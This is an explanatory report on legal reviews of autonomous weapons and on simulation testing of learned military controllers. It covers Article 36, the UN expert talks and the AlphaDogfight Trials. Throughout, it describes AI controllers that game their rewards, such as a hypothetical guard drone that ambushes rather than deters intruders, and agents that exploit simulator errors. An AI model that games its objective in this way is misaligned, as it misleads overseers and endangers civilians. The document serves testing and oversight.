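A legal review can detect a wrong objective only if the objective leads to unlawful force and somebody has shown the lawyers evidence of it. Lawyers conduct the review to decide whether a country may lawfully use a new weapon. They work mostly from documents and depend on engineers and testers for the facts.

### Who has to review new weapons

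Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, Australia, China and Russia. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined. The article creates no inspectorate, and states do not have to publish their reviews.

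The United States has reviewed weapons under its own rules since 1974, before the protocol existed. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. Weapons that need senior approval get this review twice, the first time in preliminary form.

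Few states describe their procedures in public. In Britain, military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a Ministry of Defence think tank, review weapons at several points in their procurement. Australia explained its process to the UN weapons talks in 2018, and a year later presented the legal review as one of a series of controls that begin at design and continue through training and use. Sweden assigns reviews to a standing delegation that includes technical and medical experts as well as lawyers. The Swedish model is attractive for reviewing a learned controller because a technical expert is more likely than a lawyer to ask what the controller was trained to maximize.

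The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published a guide to these reviews in 2006. The guide advises states to start reviews early and to consider a weapon's accuracy and reliability along with its legal category. It predates modern machine learning, but that advice still applies.

### What the lawyers ask

Reviewers ask broadly the same questions under Article 36 and the American rules. They might review, for example, the version of the guard drone that selects human targets itself and fires ordinary ammunition.

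- **Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon?** Treaties ban blinding lasers and chemical weapons, for example, but no treaty specifically bans autonomous drones.
- **Does it cause superfluous injury?** This means suffering that serves no military purpose. The answer depends on the ammunition, so the patrolling drone and the ambushing drone get the same one.
- **Is it indiscriminate by nature?** A weapon fails if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires.
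- **Can troops use it lawfully in the circumstances they expect?** They must be able to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions.

The controller's objective matters only to the last two questions. A drone with the wrong objective can still pass both. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if it cannot be aimed properly in any normal use, and the drone at the north gate can be aimed accurately there.

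### The guard drone's review

Directive 3000.09 does not list the evidence that lawyers must see. A review of the drone might plausibly go like this:

| Stage | Evidence | Who produces it | What could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Design description, planned targets and places of use | Program office and contractor | The ambush, if the description includes the reward function |
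| Before fielding | Test reports, accuracy figures, operators' instructions | Contractor's engineers and government testers | The fixation on the gate, if lawyers compare the tests with the planned use |
| After fielding | Incident reports, records of software changes | The units that use the drone and the service that owns it | Any of the faults, if somebody refers the case to the lawyers |

At the early stage, a lawyer who reads the reward function could notice the incentive to hide. But the lawyer might not object, because ambushing enemy fighters is lawful and armies have always done it.

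The legal problem is that some intruders may be civilians. In the invented figures for one night, the patrolling drone intercepts two intruders and the ambushing drone intercepts five. Suppose that 1 interception in 100 is an attack on a civilian whom the vision component has mistaken for a fighter. Over 100 nights, the patrolling drone then attacks 2 civilians and the ambushing drone attacks 5. Both have an error rate of 1%, so a lawyer who receives only that rate will treat them as equally safe. A lawyer applying the duty to take precautions would detect the ambush by also asking how often each drone attacks and whether a visible patrol would have made some of those attacks unnecessary.

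The test results that the lawyers receive before fielding give them their best chance to discover that the drone focuses on the gate. If the instructions tell operators to rely on the drone along the whole fence, but every test intruder came through one gate, the lawyers can see the mismatch by comparing the instructions with the results. They don't need to understand machine learning to ask for tests at the south fence.

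The drone that goes behind the hill raises the most direct legal concern. Troops must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a lawful one, and they cannot do so while the drone is out of radio contact. Testers may truthfully report that the drone obeyed every recall it received, but lawyers can still make their approval conditional on the drone staying in radio contact whenever it is allowed to fire. This condition has some force because the Department of Defense requires commanders to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and approval. It also lets an operator report a violation without knowing why the drone went behind the hill.

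### Relying on testers

One reasonable reply is that a legal review was never meant to find engineering faults. Lawyers reviewing a missile ask the people who tested its fuses how often the fuses fail, then decide whether a weapon with that failure rate can be used lawfully. If lawyers tried to diagnose a learned controller themselves, they would probably do it badly and duplicate the work of more qualified people.

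At the UN talks in September 2026, a British delegate warned that a narrow focus on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life cycle could neglect other controls that support lawful use, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On this view, design rules, testing, legal review and command all help ensure lawful use, and nobody should expect legal review to do so alone.

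The reply is right that the testers should look for the fault, but it holds only if they have done so. That is a safe assumption for a fuse, because armed forces have tested fuses for more than a century and know what to measure. The Pentagon's operational testing manual excludes reinforcement learning from its procedures, so the same assumption is not safe for the drone's controller. The testers may report accurately on the drone's vision, range and radio link without examining its objective. The lawyers see a thick test report with good results and have no particular reason to think anything is missing.

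Lawyers could modestly improve the review by requiring testers to state in writing what the controller was rewarded for and which expected conditions of use the tests left out. The testers would still be responsible for the engineering, but they would have to tell the lawyers if nobody had done it.

### Does lawful use require predictable effects?

One legal argument reaches the controller more directly:

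1. An attacker must aim at military targets and must not cause excessive civilian harm.
2. The attacker has to judge this beforehand, from the effects that the weapon is expected to have.
3. The attacker must therefore be able to anticipate and limit those effects.
4. If a learned controller makes this impossible, using the weapon is unlawful.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports this reasoning. It treats requirements of predictability and reliability as ways to carry out the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The ICRC's delegate told the same experts in September that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

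Singapore's delegate cautioned that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction, and that lawyers assess effects from a weapon's normal, intended or expected use. Canada suggested wording about effects that can be "reasonably anticipated". These views are closer to the ICRC's than they may appear, because the disagreement is over how much confidence an attacker needs. An artillery officer, for example, can choose targets lawfully without knowing where each shell will land, because firing trials have shown that most will land within a certain distance of the aim point.

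A learned controller poses a different problem because its trials may support a confident prediction that is wrong. Suppose that everyone who came through the north gate at night during training was an attacker. The drone's controller has learned to attack anyone who comes through that gate. The tests repeat the same pattern, and the drone attacks no civilians in 1,000 test nights. The lawyers reasonably conclude from this evidence that its effects are predictable and that troops can use it lawfully. Then the base begins to receive food deliveries through the north gate at night. The drone attacks the first delivery crew and would attack every later one, although nobody has changed its software.

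The comparison with artillery fails here. A gun's errors scatter around the aim point, and the scatter measured on the range tells the officer roughly what to expect in battle. The drone's error is in the choice of aim point, so its size depends on how the battlefield differs from the range. More test nights of the same kind would make the lawyers more confident without making them any more correct. (How many tests it takes to rule out rare failures is a further, statistical problem.)

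The example also shows that a weapon can be predictable and still be unlawful to use. Anyone who knew that the drone attacked whoever came through the gate could predict the attack on the delivery crew, yet using the drone during deliveries would be plainly unlawful. The law requires a correct expectation of whom the weapon will attack. For a learned controller, that requires either some knowledge of the objective its behavior serves or tests in which the likely objectives lead to different targets.

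The law also offers little remedy afterward. It generally judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who relied on 1,000 clean test nights and a favorable legal opinion has probably not committed a violation, and neither have the lawyers. This is a reason to correct the evidence before fielding the weapon rather than rely on later prosecutions.

Limits on how a weapon is used can reduce the harm from a wrong objective even if no one discovers it. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN talks, proposes limits on the types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. If the drone may attack only once before an operator must approve the next attack, the first delivery crew is still in danger but the second is much safer. The ICRC would go further, banning autonomous weapons that target people and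 restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A drone that can attack only military vehicles may still guard the north gate while intruders climb the south fence, but it will not kill the people delivering food.

### When retraining calls for a new review

A legal opinion covers the weapon the lawyers examined, and retraining can turn it into a different weapon. The directive requires new senior approval only for substantial changes, but it requires a legal review of any intended "modification". Read literally, that requirement covers every retrained controller.

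Reviewing a weapon again after every change may be impractical. If engineers retrained a base's counter-drone system every week to keep up with new enemy drones, lawyers would have to review that one system 52 times a year, and they would soon be approving it without careful examination. The December 2025 draft from the UN talks therefore calls for review only when a change has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, argued in March that the requirements in this part of the draft should become the basis for legal rules.

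The threshold is hard to apply, whether or not it is binding, because the size of a software change is a poor predictor of its effect. Engineers can rewrite thousands of lines of a drone's map display without affecting its choice of targets, while changing one number in the reward function can produce the ambush. Someone therefore has to test the changed software before anyone can decide whether the change was significant.

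A workable rule might start with engineers running the old and new controllers through the same set of simulated situations. Suppose the two choose different targets or different places to attack in 40 of 500 situations. The lawyers then read those 40 cases, which takes a day, and decide whether to reopen the review. This comparison can detect a new fault, but not one that the original review missed and both controllers share. For example, if both controllers wrongly direct attacks to the north gate, their choices match in every case.

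Some systems might also keep learning after fielding, and so change without any engineer deciding to change them. The December draft calls for states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. The guard drone meets this condition because its parameters no longer change, but it still has the wrong objective.

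The night deliveries show a further gap because they changed the drone's surroundings but not the drone. The Department of Defense requires the services to watch for such changes, but its directive prescribes more testing in response and ties the legal review to acquiring or modifying the weapon. Proposals for reviews that continue throughout a weapon's life would close this gap, and the December draft moves in that direction by applying its review and testing measures throughout the life cycle where relevant. The simplest version would be to attach a list of the legal opinion's assumptions to the opinion. If the list included "no civilians use the north gate at night", the officer who arranges deliveries would have a reason to call the lawyers.

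### What the Geneva talks agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. From 2024 to 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts worked on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a text.

The December 2025 draft would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also recommended legal reviews, and testing that includes realistic simulations of the weapon's use. By July 2026 the draft was more demanding. According to the ICRC, it called for testing in "realistic and variable" environments and set requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The word "variable" matters for detecting a wrong objective,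 because a tester who followed it would have sent intruders to more than one gate.

On September 3, in the last week of talks, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these terms as agreed in the law of war, according to another United Nations transcript. He tried to keep them by clarifying what they required, but the group adopted its report without them the next day, as Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) recounts. The final text also omitted earlier references to design and development.

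The second deletion may matter more for the guard drone. The law of war includes a duty to anticipate a weapon's effects whether or not the report uses the word "predictability". But the ambush results from a design decision, and lawyers have less reason to ask about design if the text doesn't mention it. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The American position is a little odd, because the Pentagon's own directive calls for technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain.

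Paragraph 37 of the final report still includes legal reviews. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing day, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that each state would conduct these reviews under its own existing obligations. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Other governments therefore cannot check whether a review examined a controller's objective.

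The report also defines the weapons it covers by what they are capable of doing. The chair recorded that the group had considered and rejected wording based on the purpose for which a system was designed. The capability-based definition prevents a state from escaping the rules by calling a weapon defensive, but it may also bring in equipment that nobody has treated as a weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Sensors that could feed a targeting network might then require review under Article 36. The unarmed guard drone, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out, could be one of them if it passed its sightings to an armed drone that fires without human intervention. Reviewing it would be an improvement, because an unarmed drone that concentrates too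 heavily on the north gate gives the armed one a distorted picture of where the attackers are.

None of this is binding. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of negotiating a treaty, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria argued at a preparatory meeting in September that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing, while Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations at the review conference in November, and the 128 countries agreed to keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the outcome left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.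 For now, whether a legal review examines what a controller was trained to pursue will depend on each country's lawyers and on what their testers choose to tell them.

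## Can simulation tests catch a controller that exploits its reward?

A simulation test can catch a controller that exploits its reward if the test changes the feature of training that the controller exploits, but often it doesn't. Developers train controllers in simulators because they can't fly millions of real episodes, and the easiest way to test a trained controller is to run it again in the same simulator with the same scoring rule. The guard drone that waits behind the hangar earns 47 points a night on that test, just as it did in training, while the patrolling drone earns 12.

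### How a simulator becomes test evidence

Before a Pentagon program uses simulation results as test evidence, engineers verify and validate the simulator, which includes comparing its predictions with real-world measurements. An official then accredits it, which means accepting it as good enough for one stated use.

For the guard drone, engineers might fly the real aircraft 50 times and find that the simulator predicts its endurance to within 3%. An official could then accredit the simulator for estimating endurance in winds of up to 30 knots. To accredit it for estimating how many intruders get through, the official would need evidence from tests at a real fence, where soldiers play intruders and engineers check whether the simulated intruders turn back when the soldiers do.

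In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends that testers use government-owned simulators independent of the developer and, when practical, run the exact software that the real system will carry. The Department treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns programs against relying on it too much.

Accreditation is weaker for learned controllers because the validation flights are flown in ordinary ways, so they show only that the simulator is accurate for ordinary flying. If training produces a controller that hovers two meters from a hangar wall for most of the night, its simulated performance depends on air currents that no validation flight measured. A careful official would ask where the new controller spends its time and request measurements there.

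Testers then bring in real people and equipment through live, virtual and constructive testing. The department advises them to start with mostly constructive tests, in which software simulates everything, and to add virtual and live parts as the system matures. A constructive test of the drone might cover 10,000 nights in a weekend, but some decision software works properly only in real time and becomes less realistic when sped up. In a virtual test, soldiers at consoles would steer the simulated intruders, and in a live test, the real drone would chase soldiers across a range.

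EpiSci, an autonomy company, has combined these methods in a flight test. *Phantom Menace* reports that EpiSci's software flew a simulated Chinese J-20 fighter against a pilot in a real aircraft. The trial confirmed that the software could run on the aircraft's own computer and respond to real GPS and motion sensors, which a purely constructive test could not have shown.

Using soldiers as intruders would also help expose the ambush. Scripted intruders walk into it every night, but soldiers will soon wonder where the drone is if they don't see it at the fence.

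The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the US Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. It concluded that the service's traditional sequence of developmental and then operational testing fails for such software. It urged the Air Force to invest in mixed live and simulated environments and in digital twins, which are computer models that engineers update to match real equipment.

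### Training seeks out the simulator's errors

A simulator can be right on average and still be badly wrong about the one controller that training selects. Write J(π) for the real value of a policy π and ε(π) for the simulator's error about that policy. The simulated score is then

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + ε(π).

Training searches for the policy with the highest simulated score. A policy can score high because it is good or because simulation error raises its score, so the selected policy's score tends to be too high, even if the errors average zero across all policies.

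If 1,000 policies are each worth 10 points in reality, and a simulator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the largest of the 1,000 errors will average about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, or 6.5 points. Training therefore selects a policy that scores about 16.5 in the simulator but is worth 10 in reality.

Running the winner for another 1,000 simulated nights won't reveal the problem, because the error is the same every night. The testers just become more certain of the figure 16.5. (The number of runs needed to find rare failures is a separate question.)

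The guard drone could exploit its simulator as well as its reward. Suppose the simulated intruders cannot hear. The controller learns to hover behind the hangar, but real intruders hear its rotors and go around the other side. Testers must change the simulator to expose this exploit. That change will not expose the original fault in the reward, which is that the drone earns nothing for scaring intruders away, so testers must also change how they score the drone.

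### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-documented military case is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran in 2019 and 2020 to test whether software could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Eight teams, including a university institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin, trained agents to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one fights.

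*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory organized the contest. The laboratory built the simulator around an open-source flight model and wrote practice opponents. The simplest flew straight and level, others followed scripts, and the best learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. The teams received these opponents before the first event so they could train against them.

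At the finals in August 2020, the teams' agents fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and one another on the second. The top four advanced to knockout matches, and Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Heron had trained its agent over 4 billion simulated dogfights, according to *AI Versus Ace*. The Decoder reports that the company also had the agent repeatedly fight 100 others to keep it from specializing in one type of opponent.

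Heron's agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew using a virtual reality headset. The agent won 5–0, and Banger never fired a shot. Banger survived the opening passes only in the fifth fight, by maneuvering aggressively out of the plane of the fight. Lockheed's agent, the runner-up, also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

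The design was a good test of whether the agents could handle new opponents. An agent that had only memorized how to beat the laboratory's scripts would have lost to the other teams and to the pilot. But the finals used the same simulator and damage rules as the training, so new opponents could not expose an error in either.

### What the competitors rewarded

In the contest, an aircraft damaged its opponent by pointing its nose at it, to within a cone 2 degrees wide, from 500 to 3,000 feet away. There were no bullets to aim, and Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, compares the gun to a laser beam. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's agent, give the damage per second at a distance of d feet as

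D = (3000 − d) / 2500.

Gun damage was 0.1 at a distance of 2,750 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet, 1 at 500 feet and zero at less than 500 feet. An aircraft won when its opponent's health reached zero, either through gun damage or because the opponent dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. The rules Pope and colleagues describe include no penalty for nearly hitting the other aircraft or for flying through its debris.

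An untrained agent learns little from such a score because it almost never gets its opponent into the cone. Lockheed's engineers therefore rewarded intermediate steps as well, a practice known as reward shaping. They trained one controller to get into a good position behind the opponent and two to shoot, one aggressively and one conservatively. A fourth controller chose among them 10 times a second. The first three had these rewards and penalties:

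| Reward or penalty | Positioning controller | Shooting controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for pointing at the opponent from behind | Yes | No separate term |
| Penalty for pointing away from the opponent, whatever the side | No | Yes |
| Reward for closing in from behind | Yes | No |
| Reward for getting the opponent into the gun's cone | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for being in the opponent's cone | Yes | Yes |
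| Penalty for flying too low | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for getting too close from behind | Yes | No |

The positioning controller earned up to 1 point for pointing at the opponent from behind, but lost about 1 point whenever it was in front, wherever it pointed. The shooting controllers' rewards did not favor being behind the opponent, and Pope and colleagues note that these controllers learned to attack from all sides, including head on. The positioning controller lost points for closeness only when it was behind the opponent, where the danger is overshooting. No controller lost points for risking a head-on collision.

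The controller that chose among the others had a reward close to the contest's damage score because the engineers wanted its strategies to match the scoring. This was sensible for winning the contest, but it also meant that the agent's training left out anything the contest didn't score.

Heron's agent took the head-on attack further. It turned straight toward its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In training, American military pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. Keeping that distance prevents accidents and is also useful in combat, because a plane's engine may suck in debris from an enemy blown up at close range. In its fights with other software, Heron's agent made 213 kills and was destroyed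 16 times.

### The advantage of perfect information

The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise. Banger had to judge these largely by eye through a low-resolution headset. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. Heron's side also acknowledged that the format disadvantaged the pilot, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*.

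Head-on gunnery depends heavily on such information. Two jets approaching each other at 500 miles an hour cross the firing zone in about 1.7 seconds. At 500 feet, the cone is only about 17 feet wide, so an error of 20 feet in the opponent's estimated position would cause a miss.

Pope and colleagues also found that the same agent in the same scenario could win on one type of graphics processor and lose on another. The processors' outputs differed by about a millionth, but the agent acted 50 times per simulated second and the differences accumulated. The engineers solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Testers should therefore run the controller on the hardware the fielded system will carry.

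### Which tactics were reward hacking?

The head-on attacks come closest to reward hacking. The contest used its score as a proxy for skill in air combat, and the agents raised their scores with a tactic whose main risk the score left out. Whether this was reward hacking depends on how often such attacks would destroy the attacker, which nobody measured.

Suppose that in 100 fights a head-on attacker destroys 95 enemies and loses 5 aircraft to gunfire, while a conventional pilot destroys 80 and loses 5. If an air force values its own aircraft as highly as the enemy's, the head-on attacker leads 90 to 75. If collisions and debris destroy another 5 of the attacker's aircraft, it still leads 85 to 75, and the tactic is merely unexpected. If they destroy another 20 instead, the attacker trails 70 to 75, and the tactic is reward hacking by the definition that uses human performance as the baseline.

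Whether breaking a training rule counts as reward hacking also depends on the aircraft's purpose. Training rules protect people, but an air force might be willing to lose a cheap uncrewed jet to destroy an enemy fighter. Breaking such a rule is therefore a reason to investigate an agent, but it does not prove that the agent hacked its reward.

The other behaviors are easier to classify. The organizers deliberately supplied perfect information, so using it was not reward hacking, but tactics that rely on it may fail with real sensors. Forcing an opponent below 1,000 feet is a fair tactic, since real opponents can hit the ground too. The results that changed with the graphics processor were a malfunction, because the changes did not favor any particular outcome.

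DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behavior that is unintended or against the spirit of the game. For their own agents, they preferred curriculum learning, which starts with easy tasks and gradually makes them harder. This avoids mistakes in the shaping terms, but it would not have prevented the head-on attacks, because the contest's score itself did not penalize collisions.

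Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the program for DARPA, suggested that the winning agent might have relied on an artifact of the simulation, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*. Testing this possibility required a real aircraft.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA's follow-on program, Air Combat Evolution, was designed to move in steps from simulated aircraft to small drones, then to L-39 jets and finally to F-16s (Javorsek 2021, in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*). The full-size flights took place in the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School. AI agents first flew it in December 2022.

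In 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. Officials would not reveal who won but said that the AI agents "performed well," according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the campaign included 21 test flights and that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force rode in an AI-piloted F-16 after what Johns Hopkins APL calls a battery of tests.

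Real flight is a strong test for some exploits. If a controller relied on a turn that only the simulated F-16 could make, it would fail as soon as it tried that turn in the air. Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* calls this difference between simulated and real physics the "sim-to-real gap."

But part of a practice dogfight is still simulated. Nobody fires real ammunition at a crewed aircraft, so a computer or a referee has to decide who hit whom. If that calculation omits debris, the agent faces no greater penalty for a close attack in the air than it did in the simulator. If the two aircraft also share their positions by radio, the agent still has much of the unrealistic information it had in the simulator.

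The safety pilots' record is good evidence that the agents could fly safely under test conditions. It is weaker evidence about what the agents pursued, because a safety pilot takes over when the aircraft becomes dangerous, not when it scores points in an unintended way. The number of training-rule violations per fight would be more informative. The 500-foot rule covers a risk that the AlphaDogfight score left out, and testers can check compliance from position data without knowing the agent's objective. Automatic safety limits complicate the count because they may intervene before a violation occurs.

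The teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the 21 flights. Being able to correct faults between flights is one of the main attractions of such a test aircraft, but it also means that the flights did not all test the same controller. A tactic that disappeared after one update could have returned with another.

The Air Force hopes to use this experience in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). General Atomics and Anduril flew the first prototypes in 2025. It is unclear how much of the aircraft's tactical behavior comes from learned controllers rather than hand-written rules. This matters to testers because only the learned part could have picked up an exploit in training. The program's testers could ask each supplier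 which decisions a learned controller makes, what reward it was trained to maximize, and in which simulator.

### Scoring the drone by a withheld measure

The most direct way to expose the ambush is to score the drone by something other than its training reward. Testers should keep this measure from the developers, who might otherwise add it to the reward and so remove its value as an independent check. The choice of measure is important, as the earlier figures for one night illustrate:

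| Measure | Patrolling drone | Ambushing drone | Which drone looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 12 | 47 | Ambushing |
| Intruders in the buildings, counted by door sensors | 0 | 1 | Patrolling |
| Share of approaching intruders intercepted | 33% | 83% | Ambushing |
| Intruders in the buildings, counted by the drone's camera | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The door sensors reveal the exploit because they show that more intruders reach the buildings with the drone than with the patrol, even though the drone's reward is almost four times as high. The interception rate has the same flaw as the reward, since an intruder who sees the drone and goes home lowers the rate. The drone's camera count also misses the failure, because the drone cannot see an intruder who slips past while it is hiding behind the hangar.

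Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) automated this kind of comparison in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They used five training algorithms in 15 simulated environments, including Atari games and robot movement tasks, and recorded both the training reward and a measure of the true objective. One detector flags an episode when the ratio between the two departs from its normal value, and another flags a sharp fall in their correlation. Others flag unusual sequences of actions or implausibly extreme scores.

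On 2,156 episodes that experts had labeled, the detectors had 81.7% recall and 78.4% precision. For every 100 episodes with reward hacking, they caught about 82 and wrongly flagged about 23 episodes without it. Shihab and colleagues also used agreement among the detectors to label another 13,091 episodes. They acknowledge that this is circular and do not use those episodes to measure accuracy.

These results are useful, but the method would be harder for military testers to apply. It requires a true objective that a computer can calculate, and five experts went through three rounds of discussion to agree on one for each environment. Agreeing on what counts as a secure base would probably take longer.

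The detectors also need examples of normal behavior for comparison. The finished guard drone ambushes intruders every night, so if testers used its own record as the examples, the ambushes would not look unusual. They would need examples from another source, such as the human pilots who currently patrol the fence.

### Replaying it in another simulator

An independently built simulator can expose a controller that exploits errors in the original. Return to the policy that scored 16.5 but was really worth 10. If the errors in the two simulators have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, its expected score in the new simulator is

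10 + 6.5ρ.

If the errors are unrelated, the score drops to 10 and the exploit is obvious. If their correlation is 0.8, the score drops only to 15.2, which testers might dismiss as noise.

Simulators from different companies can easily share errors, since they may use the same open-source flight model or the same study of how intruders behave. To make the guard drone's replay useful, a separate team should write its own simulated intruders without seeing the original code. If these intruders can hear rotors, the drone might intercept two a night instead of five.

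A drop like that doesn't show which simulator is right. It could come from a mistake in connecting the drone's software to the new simulator, since simulators differ in details such as how they represent rotation. Testers would have to investigate, and a few nights of testing with real soldiers might settle the question. The Department of Defense warns that limited access to a company's intellectual property can obstruct this work, so the contract should give testers the right to run the controller in other simulators.

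The replay will not expose the flaw in the reward. If the new simulator uses the old score and its intruders also cannot hear, the ambushing drone will earn about 47 points there too.

### Randomizing the conditions

In automatic domain randomization, software varies the conditions between simulated runs. It can change the surroundings, such as weather, light and terrain, and the system itself, for example by adding sensor noise or limiting its motors. Developers use it in training so that a controller does not depend on one precise set of conditions. The Department of Defense recommends it for testing too, because it generates unusual scenarios that people might not think to write.

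Domain randomization works well against some simulator exploits. If the drone depends on its motors always responding in exactly 20 milliseconds, its performance will fall when the delay varies from 10 to 60 milliseconds. Adding random errors to the opponent's position data would have tested how much the AlphaDogfight agents depended on perfect information, but Pope and colleagues left domain randomization for future work.

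Randomizing the conditions does much less to expose the ambush. Hiding behind the hangar earns reward in rain, wind and darkness, so scoring 10,000 randomized nights by the training reward would make the drone look reliable as well as effective.

Testers also have to decide which conditions to vary and by how much. The department cautions that a poor choice can bias the results and that setting realistic ranges requires expert knowledge. If testers vary the weather but never the intruders' hearing, they will miss the drone's reliance on intruders who cannot hear. And if the developers used the same ranges in training, the test covers only the range of conditions the controller was trained on.

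Randomization is more useful when combined with a withheld measure. The guidebook describes search tools that focus on conditions where a system's behavior changes sharply. Testers could direct such a tool to find the nights when the training reward and the door-sensor count disagree most. Suppose the ambushing drone catches both intruders on a night with 2, but catches 8 and lets 4 through on a night with 12. Its reward is then highest on the nights when the base is least secure, which would give testers good reason to examine the reward function even if they had never thought about deterrence.

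### Testing the score before training

Testers can also look for faults in the score before anyone trains a controller. In an evaluator stress test, they write a deliberately bad policy and check whether it gets a good score. For the guard drone, a programmer might take a day to write one script that patrols the fence and another that waits behind the hangar. If the waiting script scores higher, the designers need to fix the reward. In AlphaDogfight, a script that flew straight at its opponent and passed within 100 feet would have shown that the score did not penalize near collisions.

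Testers can also change a good policy in a way that does not improve security. For example, they might let the patrolling drone chase intruders who have already turned back. If each chase earns another 10 points, the reward encourages the drone to leave the fence unguarded while it pursues people who no longer threaten the base.

Such tests depend on somebody thinking of the bad policy, but a training algorithm will try far more policies than a team of people can. Testers could use the same kind of algorithm to train a controller to earn a high reward while letting as many intruders as possible into the buildings. Any policy it finds that does both reveals a gap in the reward, although the real controller may never use that gap.

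This search still depends on the right mission measure, and a team that equates security with catching intruders may choose the wrong one. The base commander could avoid much of this difficulty by having soldiers play intruders and try to remove 20 marked boxes from the buildings over several nights. Counting the missing boxes requires no theory of how the drone should guard them.

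## How much testing would rule out rare misbehavior?

Once testers have a good measure, such as the number of boxes missing from the buildings, they have to decide how many nights to test. If a failure is equally likely every night, about 30,000 nights without one would rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. If the failure needs a particular trigger, the number of nights matters less than whether the trigger occurs during any of them.

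### What a clean record proves

Suppose the guard drone has an unknown probability p of attacking a civilian on any one night. The chance of one clean night is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean nights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can then ask how large p would have to be to make a clean record implausible. By convention they draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean nights, the upper limit on p is 0.99%, or about 1 in 100. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean nights, or 82 years at one test range. If the drone attacks a civilian once during the tests, testers need about 47,000 nights with no second attack to support the same claim.

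The 95% confidence that testers attach to this limit means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of test programs of that length would have a clean record. It does not mean that the drone is 95% likely to be safe.

Limits that sound low can also be too high for a fleet. After 1,000 clean nights, the limit is 0.3% a night. If 100 drones each attacked a civilian at that rate, there would be an attack about every three nights.

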